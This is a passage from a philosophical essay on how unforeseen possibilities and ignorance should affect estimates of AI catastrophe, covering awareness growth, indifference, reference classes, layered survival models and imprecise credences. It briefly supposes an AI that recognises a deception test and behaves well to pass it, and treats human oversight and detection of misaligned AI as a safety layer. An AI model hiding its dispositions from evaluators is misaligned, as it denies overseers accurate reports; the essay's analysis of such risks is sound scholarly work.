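Economists have mostly responded by loosening the rule. In Karni and Vierø's original model, every newly discovered state of the world is incompatible with all the old ones, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible there. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general rule for cases in which becoming aware of something also carries information. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out states that previously seemed possible. Schipper (2025) describes someone who is slightly unsure of her starting probabilities and may abandon them when she encounters a new idea. These versions fit more cases because they constrain beliefs less, and none of them requires a discovery about AI to move the old odds in a particular direction.

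### Does a new danger add to the total?

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different problem. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the ratios between your old probabilities must stay the same, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the probability that the singer is the other tenant must be zero.

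Steele and Stefánsson have proposed a restricted rule that preserves the ratio between two possibilities only when the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them. This rule gives a sensible answer here. The landlord and Bob remain equally likely at, say, 0.4 each, the other tenant gets 0.2, and the probability that some tenant is singing rises to 0.6.

Mahtani then describes a case with the same structure. You are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you discover that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The restricted rule would again keep the two original outcomes equally likely, at perhaps 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5, and only the lion's probability should fall to make room for Stonehenge. Mahtani concludes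 that no plausible restriction will make the rule work, and that the right answer depends on how the person was disposed to treat the possibility before she was aware of it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the cases show a stage is missing, because before anyone can apply a rule for extending her beliefs, she needs an account of how the new possibility changes the set of possibilities she is working with.

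The same ambiguity affects estimates of AI catastrophe, so two people who start with the same number and discover the same danger may reasonably end up with different numbers. One person may have reached 0.10 by adding up the routes to disaster she could think of. If she discovers another route and gives it 0.10, her total rises to 0.19, as in the calculation above. Another person may have reached 0.10 from a general judgement about how well humanity copes with powerful technologies. For her, the new route is like Stonehenge, one more way the outcome she already feared could come about, so her total can stay at 0.10.

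### Can you expect a discovery to raise your estimate?

The rules so far apply after a discovery. Whether someone should change her estimate now because she expects to discover things later is a separate question. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø's 2013 model contains no beliefs about becoming aware of new possibilities, though they added such beliefs in later work.

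Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person can expect to think of something new without knowing what it will be. For example, people go to film festivals partly in the hope of finding genres they have never heard of, and they can still compare going with staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson use a "subjective catch-all" to represent only the possibilities that the person herself suspects she has missed. She treats it much like any vague event, such as "some unusual road incident occurs".

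They then propose a rule for this, Awareness Reflection. If someone predicts that she will only gain awareness between now and some later date, her present credence in any claim she can already state should equal the credence she expects to have then. The rule does for new ideas what conservation of expected evidence does for new evidence. The informal argument is that her later self will differ from her only in having thought of more, and she has no reason to distrust that later self.

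They also give a betting argument, adapted from van Fraassen's argument for his own principle. Suppose that someone planning a day at the beach suspects there is a kind of weather she has overlooked. She thinks there is an even chance that, once she has identified it, she will put sunshine at 20%. But on the assumption that she will end up there, she now puts sunshine at 30%. A bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

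- $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if she ends up at 20% and the day is sunny
- $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if she does not end up at 20%
- $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if she does end up at 20%

She has spent $35. If her probability of a sunny day does not end up at 20%, she collects $30. If it does, she collects $10, and the bookmaker pays her another $20, now a fair price, for her promise to hand over $100 if the day is sunny. That promise cancels out her first ticket, so she gets $30 in this case too and loses $5 whatever happens.

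Awareness Reflection is weaker than a plan to keep all the old ratios. Suppose she gives sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and the overlooked weather 0.2. She thinks that once she identifies the overlooked weather, she is equally likely to move to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud or to 0.2 for sun and 0.6 for cloud. So she is certain that the ratio between sun and cloud will change. But the average of her possible future probabilities is still 0.4 for each, so she doesn't need to change her probabilities today.

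The rule also applies only if she does not expect the experience to distort her judgement or transform her outlook, and only if she can say which credences she might end up with. Someone who cannot describe the coming discovery may doubt that she can meet the second condition. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she only has to predict the discovery's effect on claims she already understands. This seems reasonable for weather at the beach, but it is very hard to do for AI over several decades. The rule does not apply to someone who can't make such predictions, so she has not broken it.

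### How dangerous are the undiscovered possibilities?

Even where Awareness Reflection applies, it does not establish the symmetry baseline. In the earlier example, q = 0.10 and u = 0.3. A new possibility takes 0.10 out of the catch-all, leaving 0.2. We assume the discovery changes nothing else, including r for what remains.

| r | Overall credence now | If the discovery is catastrophic | If it is safe | Chance of a catastrophic discovery that leaves the expected credence unchanged |
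|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.02 |

A person in any of these rows satisfies the rule if she expects discoveries to be catastrophic at the rate r she has already assigned to unforeseen possibilities. The rule forbids only an estimate that she expects new ideas to raise or lower on average, so it permits both an r of 0.40 and an r of 0.10.

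To get from there to the symmetry baseline, she must assume that undiscovered possibilities, weighted by their probability, are catastrophic at the same rate as the ones she has considered. One argument for this treats her list as a sample. If dangerous possibilities are no easier or harder to think of than safe ones, the possibilities people have missed should resemble the ones they have found. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom Mahtani quotes, offers a different kind of support. He holds that discovering one's categories were too coarse "does not give one any reason to change" one's attitude to them. Someone whose 0.10 was a judgement about AI as a whole could say that it already covered the unforeseen details.

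Both arguments are open to challenge. People search harder for some kinds of possibilities than others and find familiar mechanisms first, so the possibilities they have missed may differ systematically from those they have listed. Bradley's principle concerns possibilities that subdivide the old categories, and the cinema example shows that even those can shift the odds. Earman did not think shaving off gave an adequate account of scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones. If AI brings surprises of that kind, the existing list may be a poor guide to them.

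Steele and Stefánsson also describe a decision in which it seems perfectly rational to lean one way about the unforeseen. A policymaker is considering whether to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She would go ahead on every contingency she can list, but she declines because nobody has tried this on a global scale and she thinks that what she has overlooked is likely to be bad. Her choice is coherent, and it shows that she expects worse from the unforeseen than from the possibilities she has considered. Someone who judges AI development in the same way has an r above q, while someone who expects engineers to invent safeguards that nobody has yet imagined may have an r below q.

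Past surprises could support either view. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it worked. Other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out much worse. Knowing that such projects often produce surprises would justify a larger u for the next one. To estimate r, a planner would also need to know how many of the surprises were harmful.

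## What probability does complete ignorance leave you with?

Someone with no record of past surprises still needs a value for r, the rate at which unforeseen developments lead to catastrophe. The three defaults mentioned earlier are one half, a base rate that is low because no invention has yet killed everyone, and q, the estimate from her model.

The table applies each choice to three people who each give the catch-all a probability of 0.3 but start from different model estimates. It uses 0.01 as the low base rate.

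| Model estimate (q) | Overall credence if r = 0.5 | If r = 0.01 | If r = q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.633 | 0.90 |

An r of one half moves everyone's probability of catastrophe towards the middle, raising the most optimistic person's almost sixteenfold and lowering the most pessimistic person's somewhat. Using the low base rate as r lowers the probability for anyone who starts above it, and an r equal to q leaves every probability unchanged. All three people admit to the same amount of ignorance, so the admission alone doesn't determine which column they should use.

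### Equal probabilities for what?

The usual argument for one half is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when you have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works well for a die, giving each face a probability of 1/6, because you already know a lot about dice, including that they have six faces of the same shape. Without such knowledge, your answer depends on how you happen to list the possibilities.

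Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, retells a case from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name. We know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we treat these three possibilities as equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we could also say that he comes from either France or the British Isles. If we treat those two possibilities as equally likely, the probability of France is 1/2, even though we have learned nothing new about the man.

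Choosing the longer list because it is more detailed doesn't solve the problem, since we could also divide France into its regions, and the more regions we listed, the more likely the man would be to come from France. Norton also discusses a case in which neither description is more detailed than the other. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, with at most twice as much of one as of the other. If every ratio of water to wine in that range is equally likely, the probability that the glass holds more wine than water is 1/3. If every ratio of wine to water is equally likely, it is 2/3. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first in the ratio, so we have no reason to prefer either. In *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel examines a similar puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand and concludes that it still refutes the general principle,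 because the proposed solutions fail.

The same thing happens with AI. If the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, catastrophe gets 1/2. If we divide catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, it gets 2/3. If we leave catastrophe whole and divide the good outcomes into stalled progress, a worldwide ban and safe AI, it gets 1/4.

Norton concludes that complete ignorance cannot be represented by a probability distribution. A person can properly assign equal probabilities only when she knows enough to choose the right way to divide the possibilities, and then her ignorance isn't complete. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, replies that a Bayesian can represent ignorance with a set of probability functions. This avoids the unsuitable starting probabilities but no longer gives a single probability.

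### Bloxors and starships

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander illustrates his 50% rule with the question "are bloxors greeblic?" The words mean nothing, so a reader has no more reason to believe that bloxors are greeblic than that they aren't. Only a probability of 50% makes a statement and its denial equally likely.

The rule can give inconsistent probabilities when someone applies it to several statements at once. Suppose she also wonders whether bloxors are red, blue or green all over. If she gives each colour 50%, her probabilities add up to 150%, although a thing can't be more than one colour all over. She can avoid this by noticing that the colours exclude one another, but then she is no longer totally uncertain about the statements. Nobody is totally uncertain in this sense about AI catastrophe either. We understand what the words mean, and we know that catastrophe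 excludes other outcomes, such as lasting prosperity under human control or a future in which AI matters little, so these outcomes can't all have a probability of 50%.

The rule is more useful as an objection than as a way to get an estimate. Someone who says only that nobody knows what will happen, as Alexander takes Cowen to be saying, has given no reason for either a low probability or 50%. Alexander himself puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and says he reached that number by thinking about the question a lot.

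Alexander is also right to reject counting scenarios as a way of turning ignorance into a number. Suppose astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens may want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor, or they may have died long ago and left the ship drifting. Someone who lists a hundred such scenarios, only one of which has the aliens killing everyone, might put the risk at 1%, and she could halve it by inventing another hundred harmless ones. Alexander objects that the scenarios are not equally specific or equally likely. In one of his, the aliens hand out gingerbread cookies because their religion requires it, which should count for less than the much broader possibility that they want to study us.

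A more fearful person could use the same method but list ninety-nine ways the aliens might kill everyone and one way they might not. Alexander's objection also applies to the shortest list, which has only two possibilities: the aliens kill everyone or they don't. Giving each 50% assumes that they are equally likely, and nothing we know about the ship supports that assumption.

### Which record counts?

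A base rate has the advantage of coming from events that happened, but someone has to choose the reference class, the set of past cases to which a new one is compared. Alexander first offers about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. He then offers about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species followed a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*. By his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, so the base rate is about 100%. Advanced AI would be an invention, and it might also be a more intelligent successor. Users of the rationalist forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

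Both records have problems. The count of inventions that have killed everyone must be zero, because otherwise nobody would be left to count them. Evolution produced the successor species without a designer, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not been wiped out by it. Someone could weigh these points and decide that one record is a better guide to AI than the other, but she would then be arguing about how AI resembles or differs from past cases, which using a base rate was supposed to make unnecessary.

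The extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths are no better as comparisons, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published by AI as Normal Technology. They argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and conclude that we can't predict the odds of extinction from AI by generalising from the past. If they are right, we can't estimate r from a historical record, but it doesn't follow that r is low.

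Even with an agreed record, turning it into a probability can require the principle of indifference. A hundred harmless inventions don't prove that the next one has no chance of killing everyone. A standard way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible long-run frequency as equally likely. After s catastrophes in n cases, the probability of a catastrophe in the next case is:

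(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the inventions, this gives 1/102, or about 1%. For twelve successor species that all replaced their predecessors, it gives 13/14, or about 93%. But someone could treat every possible sequence of outcomes as equally likely, as if each case were the toss of a fair coin. The next case would then have a probability of 1/2 whichever record she used. So for the inventions, indifference can lead to about 1% or to 50%, depending on which possibilities she treats as equally likely.

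A record of inventions is also the wrong basis for estimating r, because it covers every way in which an invention might have led to catastrophe, including ways that people foresaw. A suitable record would include only the cases in which something unforeseen decided the outcome. Someone who trusts the full record as a guide to AI should apply it to her overall credence, and if it gives her 1%, she should ask why her own list of possibilities gave her 10%.

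### Even odds in a model with four layers

Perhaps a careful analysis could supply the right way to divide the possibilities. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways in which each could fail:

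- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues use "destruction" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a loss of political control alone, and they consider the next few thousand years.

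They treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is a product:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

If each of the four layers has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. But assigning even odds to catastrophe itself gives 50%, and the same framework allows other ways of being indifferent.

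| What gets equal probability | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Doom and survival | 50% |
| The truth and falsity of each of the two premises | 25% |
| Doom and the four survival stories, taken as five exclusive outcomes | 20% |
| The success and failure of each of the four layers | 6.25% |

These are different beliefs about the world. Four equally reliable layers give a 50% probability of doom only if each has about a 16% chance of working, so someone who moves from the last row to the first has become much more pessimistic about every form of protection. If someone instead listed four ways for AI to destroy humanity, and gave each an even chance of happening if the earlier ones hadn't, the probability of doom would be 93.75%.

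Cappelen and colleagues give 6.25% as the figure for a "moderate optimist", not for someone who is completely ignorant. Someone who gives each layer a 10% chance of holding gets about a 66% chance of catastrophe, and someone who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%. They consider the last estimate unreasonable because each layer faces its own obstacle. For example, the money and talent going into AI count against a technical plateau, and a ban would need the whole world to agree to forgo the benefits of advanced AI.

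They also argue that it is hard to get below 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. That leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so the risk stays under 5% only if alignment or oversight works more than three-quarters of the time. This argument depends on whether those two figures are plausible, which is a question about AI and politics, and it doesn't assume even odds. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that they don't regard their four-way division as uniquely correct, so an ignorant person can't rely on it to decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely.

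### Does indifference support a higher figure?

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone who is indifferent about every layer of this model should end up above 6.25%, because the layers depend on one another. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably rely on AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Having no reason to favour either kind, he gives each half of oversight's 50%. Once alignment has failed, the methods that need it have failed too, so oversight has only a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

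0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but a rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%. He then counts a successful ban as a crude form of oversight, which makes three kinds of method, and splits the 50% chance of success equally among them. If the ban and alignment have both failed, only the third kind is left, with a one in six chance of working, and the probability of doom rises to about 10.4%.

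In the original model, 50% is the chance that oversight works if alignment has failed. Grossi mistakenly treats it as the chance that oversight works at all, then subtracts the part that needs alignment. Out of 200 hypothetical futures in which neither plateau occurs, alignment succeeds in 100 and fails in the other 100. Oversight also works in 100, through aligned AI in 50 and by other means in 50. Grossi equates these other means with oversight as Cappelen and colleagues define it, which is incompatible with alignment, so all 50 of those futures must be among the 100 in which alignment fails. Oversight therefore works in half of the futures in which alignment fails, and the probability of doom is again 6.25%.

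The 9.375% figure requires the other means to work equally often whether or not alignment succeeds, so that only 25 of the 50 futures are among the failures. That conflicts with the definition, though it may be a reasonable view of oversight. Grossi also assumes that aligned AI always provides oversight, so oversight works in all 100 futures with aligned AI. If it works in only 100 futures altogether, it never works when alignment fails, and the probability of doom is 12.5%.

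The version with three kinds of method can lower the estimate. Out of 24 futures without a technical plateau, humanity bans the research in 12, alignment succeeds in 6 of the rest, and both fail in the last 6. Oversight works in 12 of the 24, with 4 through a ban, 4 through aligned AI and 4 by other means. If those last 4 futures have neither a ban nor aligned AI, they must be among the 6 where both fail, which leaves 2 of the 24 with no protection. There is also an even chance of a technical plateau, so the probability of doom is 0.5 × 2/24, or about 4.2%.

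Grossi is right that dependence between layers matters. If overseers will need aligned AI, then a failure of alignment makes oversight more likely to fail too, and anyone who had overlooked this should raise their estimate of the risk. But this is a claim about how oversight will work, so it is evidence. Grossi also relies on evidence in an analogy adapted from Cappelen and colleagues, in which a castaway waits for a boat from either of two companies. In Grossi's version, her chances look worse because she learns that the second company may depend on the first to tell it where she is.

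Grossi is more persuasive about the catch-all entry, "other survival stories", which Cappelen and colleagues suggest one could add to their list. If this entry has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the four known stories fail, the probability of doom drops from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or even a range.

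The estimate can only fall here because the new entry contains only ways to survive, so its catastrophe rate is zero by definition. As the philosopher Dung points out, leaving out survival stories makes an estimate of doom too high. But the unforeseen may also include new dangers, or ways for the known protections to fail. Vredenburgh, another philosopher who commented on the paper, doubts that the danger would end if one of the four stories came true. AI that has stopped improving could still spread through the economy and government until they became fragile, much as banks can gradually become vulnerable to a financial crisis.

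### What can be said for r = q

Setting r equal to q treats catastrophe and the catch-all as independent. Someone who does this would be exactly as worried as before if she learned that something she had never considered would decide the outcome. This default is more practical than the other two because the line between what a person has considered and what she hasn't is often blurred. One person may count "AI escapes human control by some means or other" as considered, while another with the same knowledge counts only the means she can describe and leaves the rest to the catch-all. They will give different values for u, but if both set r equal to q, the difference doesn't affect how far either moves from her model estimate.

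It also lets people use what they know. Someone may put q at 2% because she has found AI developers to be careful and governments quick to react. If she then sets r at one half, she is assuming that this care and speed would not help with a danger she hadn't thought of. It seems more reasonable to expect careful people to cope better with surprises too.

But the default r = q takes its value from q, so it is only as good as the evidence behind q and does not measure ignorance. The default is 6.25% if q came from even odds at each of four layers, and 20% if it came from giving equal probability to doom and each survival story.

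That evidence also has to apply to the unforeseen. Suppose someone gives AI a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, based on her general view of how people handle dangerous technologies. She then studies the dangers people have described, finds some of them worse than she expected and moves to a q of 10%. What she has learned may not apply to dangers that nobody has described. If it doesn't, her r should still be 3%, and with a u of 0.3 her overall credence is 7.9%. Another person may start at 20% and reach the same q because the known dangers look manageable. If her r stays at 20%, her overall credence is 13%.

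Each of them can still use what she found. If most of the dangers the first person studied turned out worse than she expected, she has some reason to think the ones she hasn't studied are worse too, and her r should lie between 3% and 10%. How far it should move depends on how much the unforeseen dangers resemble the known ones. It should reach q only if her findings apply just as well to possibilities she has never thought of, and the reasons she overlooked them are unrelated to how dangerous they are.

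## What changes if the ignorance cannot be put into one number?

Someone may reject every default value for r because nothing she knows about unforeseen developments favours one figure over another. Admitting ignorance then changes her opinion about AI catastrophe by turning a single probability into a range, or by widening a range she already had. This doesn't raise or lower her estimate. But to act, she needs a rule for choosing between options, and many rules give more weight to one end of the range than to the other.

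### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. In his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He wanted to explain why businesses make profits when perfect competition should push the price of a product down to what it costs to make. Measurable risk doesn't prevent this, because a shipper who knows that one cargo in a hundred sinks can treat the losses as an ordinary cost. Knight concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that nobody can measure. In the same year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities can't be given a numerical value.

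The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a problem that Daniel Ellsberg posed in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable. In both cases, people pick the bet whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for not red.

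A person with an imprecise credence holds a set of probability functions, which the Encyclopedia suggests picturing as a committee whose members each have precise opinions. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for blue cover every value from 0 to 2/3. This makes Ellsberg's choices permissible, but *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) points out that it doesn't explain why a person makes them. One suggestion is that people are suspicious, since anyone who offers a bet in real life may have an advantage. But a person who suspects that the urn is stacked against her has a reason for her choices beyond not knowing what it contains.

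The main argument for ranges is that a single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses will give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. With ranges, the first person can still say 0.5, while the second can give the whole range from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference shows in how much new evidence would change each person's number. A single toss should hardly change the first person's but could change the second's quite a lot. By the same reasoning, someone could put the probability of AI catastrophe at exactly 10% and add that modest evidence would change her estimate.

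*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where we can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them, and argues that with frontier AI we can't even complete the list. It proposes that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each one. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, and have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Repeating the exercise for AI should gradually reduce u, the probability of the catch-all. It would be less useful for estimating r, because the scenarios are all catastrophes and r also depends on safeguards that nobody has imagined.

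### A wider interval

Suppose she puts her model estimate q somewhere between 0.05 and 0.20, gives the catch-all a probability of 0.3, and accepts any r from 0 to 1. Her overall credence, (1 − u)q + ur, is lowest when q and r are both at their lowest and highest when both are at their highest:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.035

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44

Her range was 0.05 to 0.20 and is now 0.035 to 0.44. The midpoint has risen from 0.125 to 0.2375, but that is not a reason for alarm, because she adopted a range when she had no grounds for choosing any value within it, including the midpoint. The midpoint also depends on the scale. If she measures the new range in odds (the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of its absence), the midpoint corresponds to a probability of about 0.29 instead of 0.2375.

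The midpoint can also fall. If a pessimist puts q between 0.80 and 0.95, her range becomes 0.56 to 0.965, and her midpoint falls from 0.875 to 0.7625. In both cases, using the old midpoint as q and one half as r gives the new midpoint. Anyone who treats the new midpoint as a best guess has therefore gone back to the 50% default for r.

A large u also doesn't widen her overall range by itself. If she thinks r lies between 0.05 and 0.20, the same range as q, her overall range stays at 0.05 to 0.20 whatever value she gives u. If she knew that r was exactly 0.10, her overall range would shrink to 0.065 to 0.17. When q and r can vary independently, admitting ignorance widens the overall range only if her range for r is wider than her range for q.

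She cannot learn about r if she lets it be anything from 0 to 1, though that may seem like the most open-minded choice. Her committee then has a member who gives catastrophe a probability of zero if something unforeseen decides the outcome, and another who gives it a probability of one. Conditionalizing cannot change either figure, so her range for r will still run from 0 to 1 however many unforeseen developments turn out well or badly. To learn anything about r, she has to exclude the most extreme members, which already requires an opinion about the unforeseen.

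### Evidence that widens the range whatever it is

Conservation of expected evidence still applies to each member of the committee, but not to the ends of the range. Suppose a company is about to test a new AI system for deception. All the members put the probability of catastrophe at 0.10 and the probability that the system passes at 0.5, but they disagree about what a pass would mean. Some would take it as a sign that the system is honest. Others think a really dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, so a pass would worry them. Their probabilities of catastrophe given a pass cover every value from 0.02 to 0.18.

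Each member's two possible credences must average 0.10, so a member who would drop to 0.02 after one result would rise to 0.18 after the other. Some members would drop after a pass and others after a failure, so either result takes the committee from unanimity at 0.10 to a range of 0.02 to 0.18.

This is an example of dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in a 1993 paper. Someone who judges the danger by the top of her range can know today that she will be more worried tomorrow, although no member of the committee expects to become more worried on average. She can also know that the bottom of the range will fall. Her present 0.10 lies inside the later range, so she satisfies van Fraassen's General Reflection, but moving to 0.18 in advance would be a mistake.

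Critics often object to imprecise credences because they allow dilation, and it seems odd that more evidence leaves a person with less of an opinion. Eva and Stern reply in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows rational people to lose opinions in this way. The loss seems reasonable in the example. She could stay at 0.10 only by ignoring the test, and almost everyone on the committee thinks the result matters, though they disagree about in which direction.

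### How a decision rule adds a lean

The usual advice for decisions under risk is to choose the option with the best expected value, which requires a single probability. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) explains that people who replace that probability with something else also need a different rule for choosing.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that costs 25 units would certainly prevent it. With a probability range of 0.05 to 0.20, the expected loss without the precaution is between 5 and 20 units, so the whole committee agrees that the precaution isn't worth buying. After she admits her ignorance, the expected loss is between 3.5 and 44 units, and the committee is split.

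Under the maxmin rule, she picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Going without the precaution could mean an expected loss of 44, so she takes the precaution and loses 25 instead. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, lets her mix the worst and best expected results in proportions she chooses. The table shows the probability of catastrophe she would in effect be using in this decision.

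| Weight on the worst case | Before admitting ignorance | After admitting ignorance | Does she buy the precaution afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maxmin) | 0.20 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2375 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.136 | No |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.035 | No |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, but she has chosen a different weight for the worst case in each. Nothing she knows about AI determined that choice. If the weight is below about 0.06, admitting ignorance makes her less cautious than before.

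A person who follows maxmin doesn't believe that the probability of catastrophe is 0.44. If she did, she would pay up to $44 for a ticket worth $100 if there is a catastrophe (again ignoring the difficulty of collecting). Under maxmin she would pay at most $3.50, because the worst case for the ticket holder is that catastrophe is unlikely. She would pay at most $56 for a ticket worth $100 if there is no catastrophe. Ellsberg's bettors show the same pattern when they avoid betting either on blue or against it.

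Maxmin also doesn't always favour precautions. If the precaution in the example might have unforeseen side effects that put its expected loss anywhere between 10 and 60 units, she would reject it, because its worst case of 60 is worse than the 44 she would risk by doing nothing. The rule selects the option with the least bad worst case, and whether that means more or less AI development depends on what people know about each option.

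The philosopher Adam Elga argues that such caution can be irrational. Suppose one bet loses $10 if some statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both earns $5 whatever happens. Now suppose someone puts the statement's probability between 0.1 and 0.8, and judges each bet separately by its worst expected result. She rejects the first because it loses $5 on average at a probability of 0.8, and the second because it loses $7.50 on average at 0.1. She could avoid rejecting both by considering the two bets together, but then her rule has to cover whole plans, and she has to know that a second bet is coming.

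### Is there a reason to expect symmetry?

Ranges also make the flaw in the symmetry baseline easy to see. Having no reason to think that r differs from q doesn't give her a reason to think they are equal, because she may have no reason for any view about r.

In another of Elga's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. These draws hardly make 2/3 the right probability that the next object is toothpaste, even though two of the three objects were toothpaste and we have no particular reason to think 2/3 is too high or too low.

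Even balanced reasons about direction wouldn't be enough to make r average out to q. Suppose q is 0.10, and she thinks unforeseen developments are equally likely to be safer than the known ones, with an r of 0.02, or more dangerous, with an r of 0.40. The average r is 0.21, more than twice q, so with a u of 0.3 her overall credence would be 0.133. When r is equally likely to be above or below q, it averages out to q only if the possible errors are the same size in both directions, and when q is close to 0 there is much more room for error upwards.

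The philosopher Hilary Greaves draws a related distinction about the consequences of actions. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of many later events, including which children people conceive. A descendant of one of those children might become a tyrant. But it is just as easy to imagine that walking past leads to a tyrant, and you have no evidence favoring either story. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it seems reasonable here to treat the unforeseeable effects as cancelling out.

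In what she calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A donation that pays for malaria nets saves lives, but it may also change population size and economic growth, which could do good or harm for generations. You know something about how these effects work, so the two sides aren't symmetric, but you don't know enough to add them up. Treating them as equal would be as arbitrary as any other exact answer.

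We know nothing specific about unforeseen effects, but we do know that people search for effects unevenly, and what they find is some evidence about what they have missed. Suppose the supporters of a project discover a way it could backfire. This may suggest that more such problems remain, or that their search is working and few are left. Both readings have some force, and it would be a coincidence if they balanced exactly, as they would in a case of simple cluelessness.

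Someone who thinks the unknown effects of two options cancel exactly can choose between them on a small known advantage, but someone who suspends judgement about those effects can't. Similarly, someone whose probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.035 to 0.44 can't say whether catastrophe is more likely than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten, and she still couldn't if a second ball were black. If she had thought the two events equally likely, the second black ball would have made her consider drawing a black ball more likely than catastrophe.

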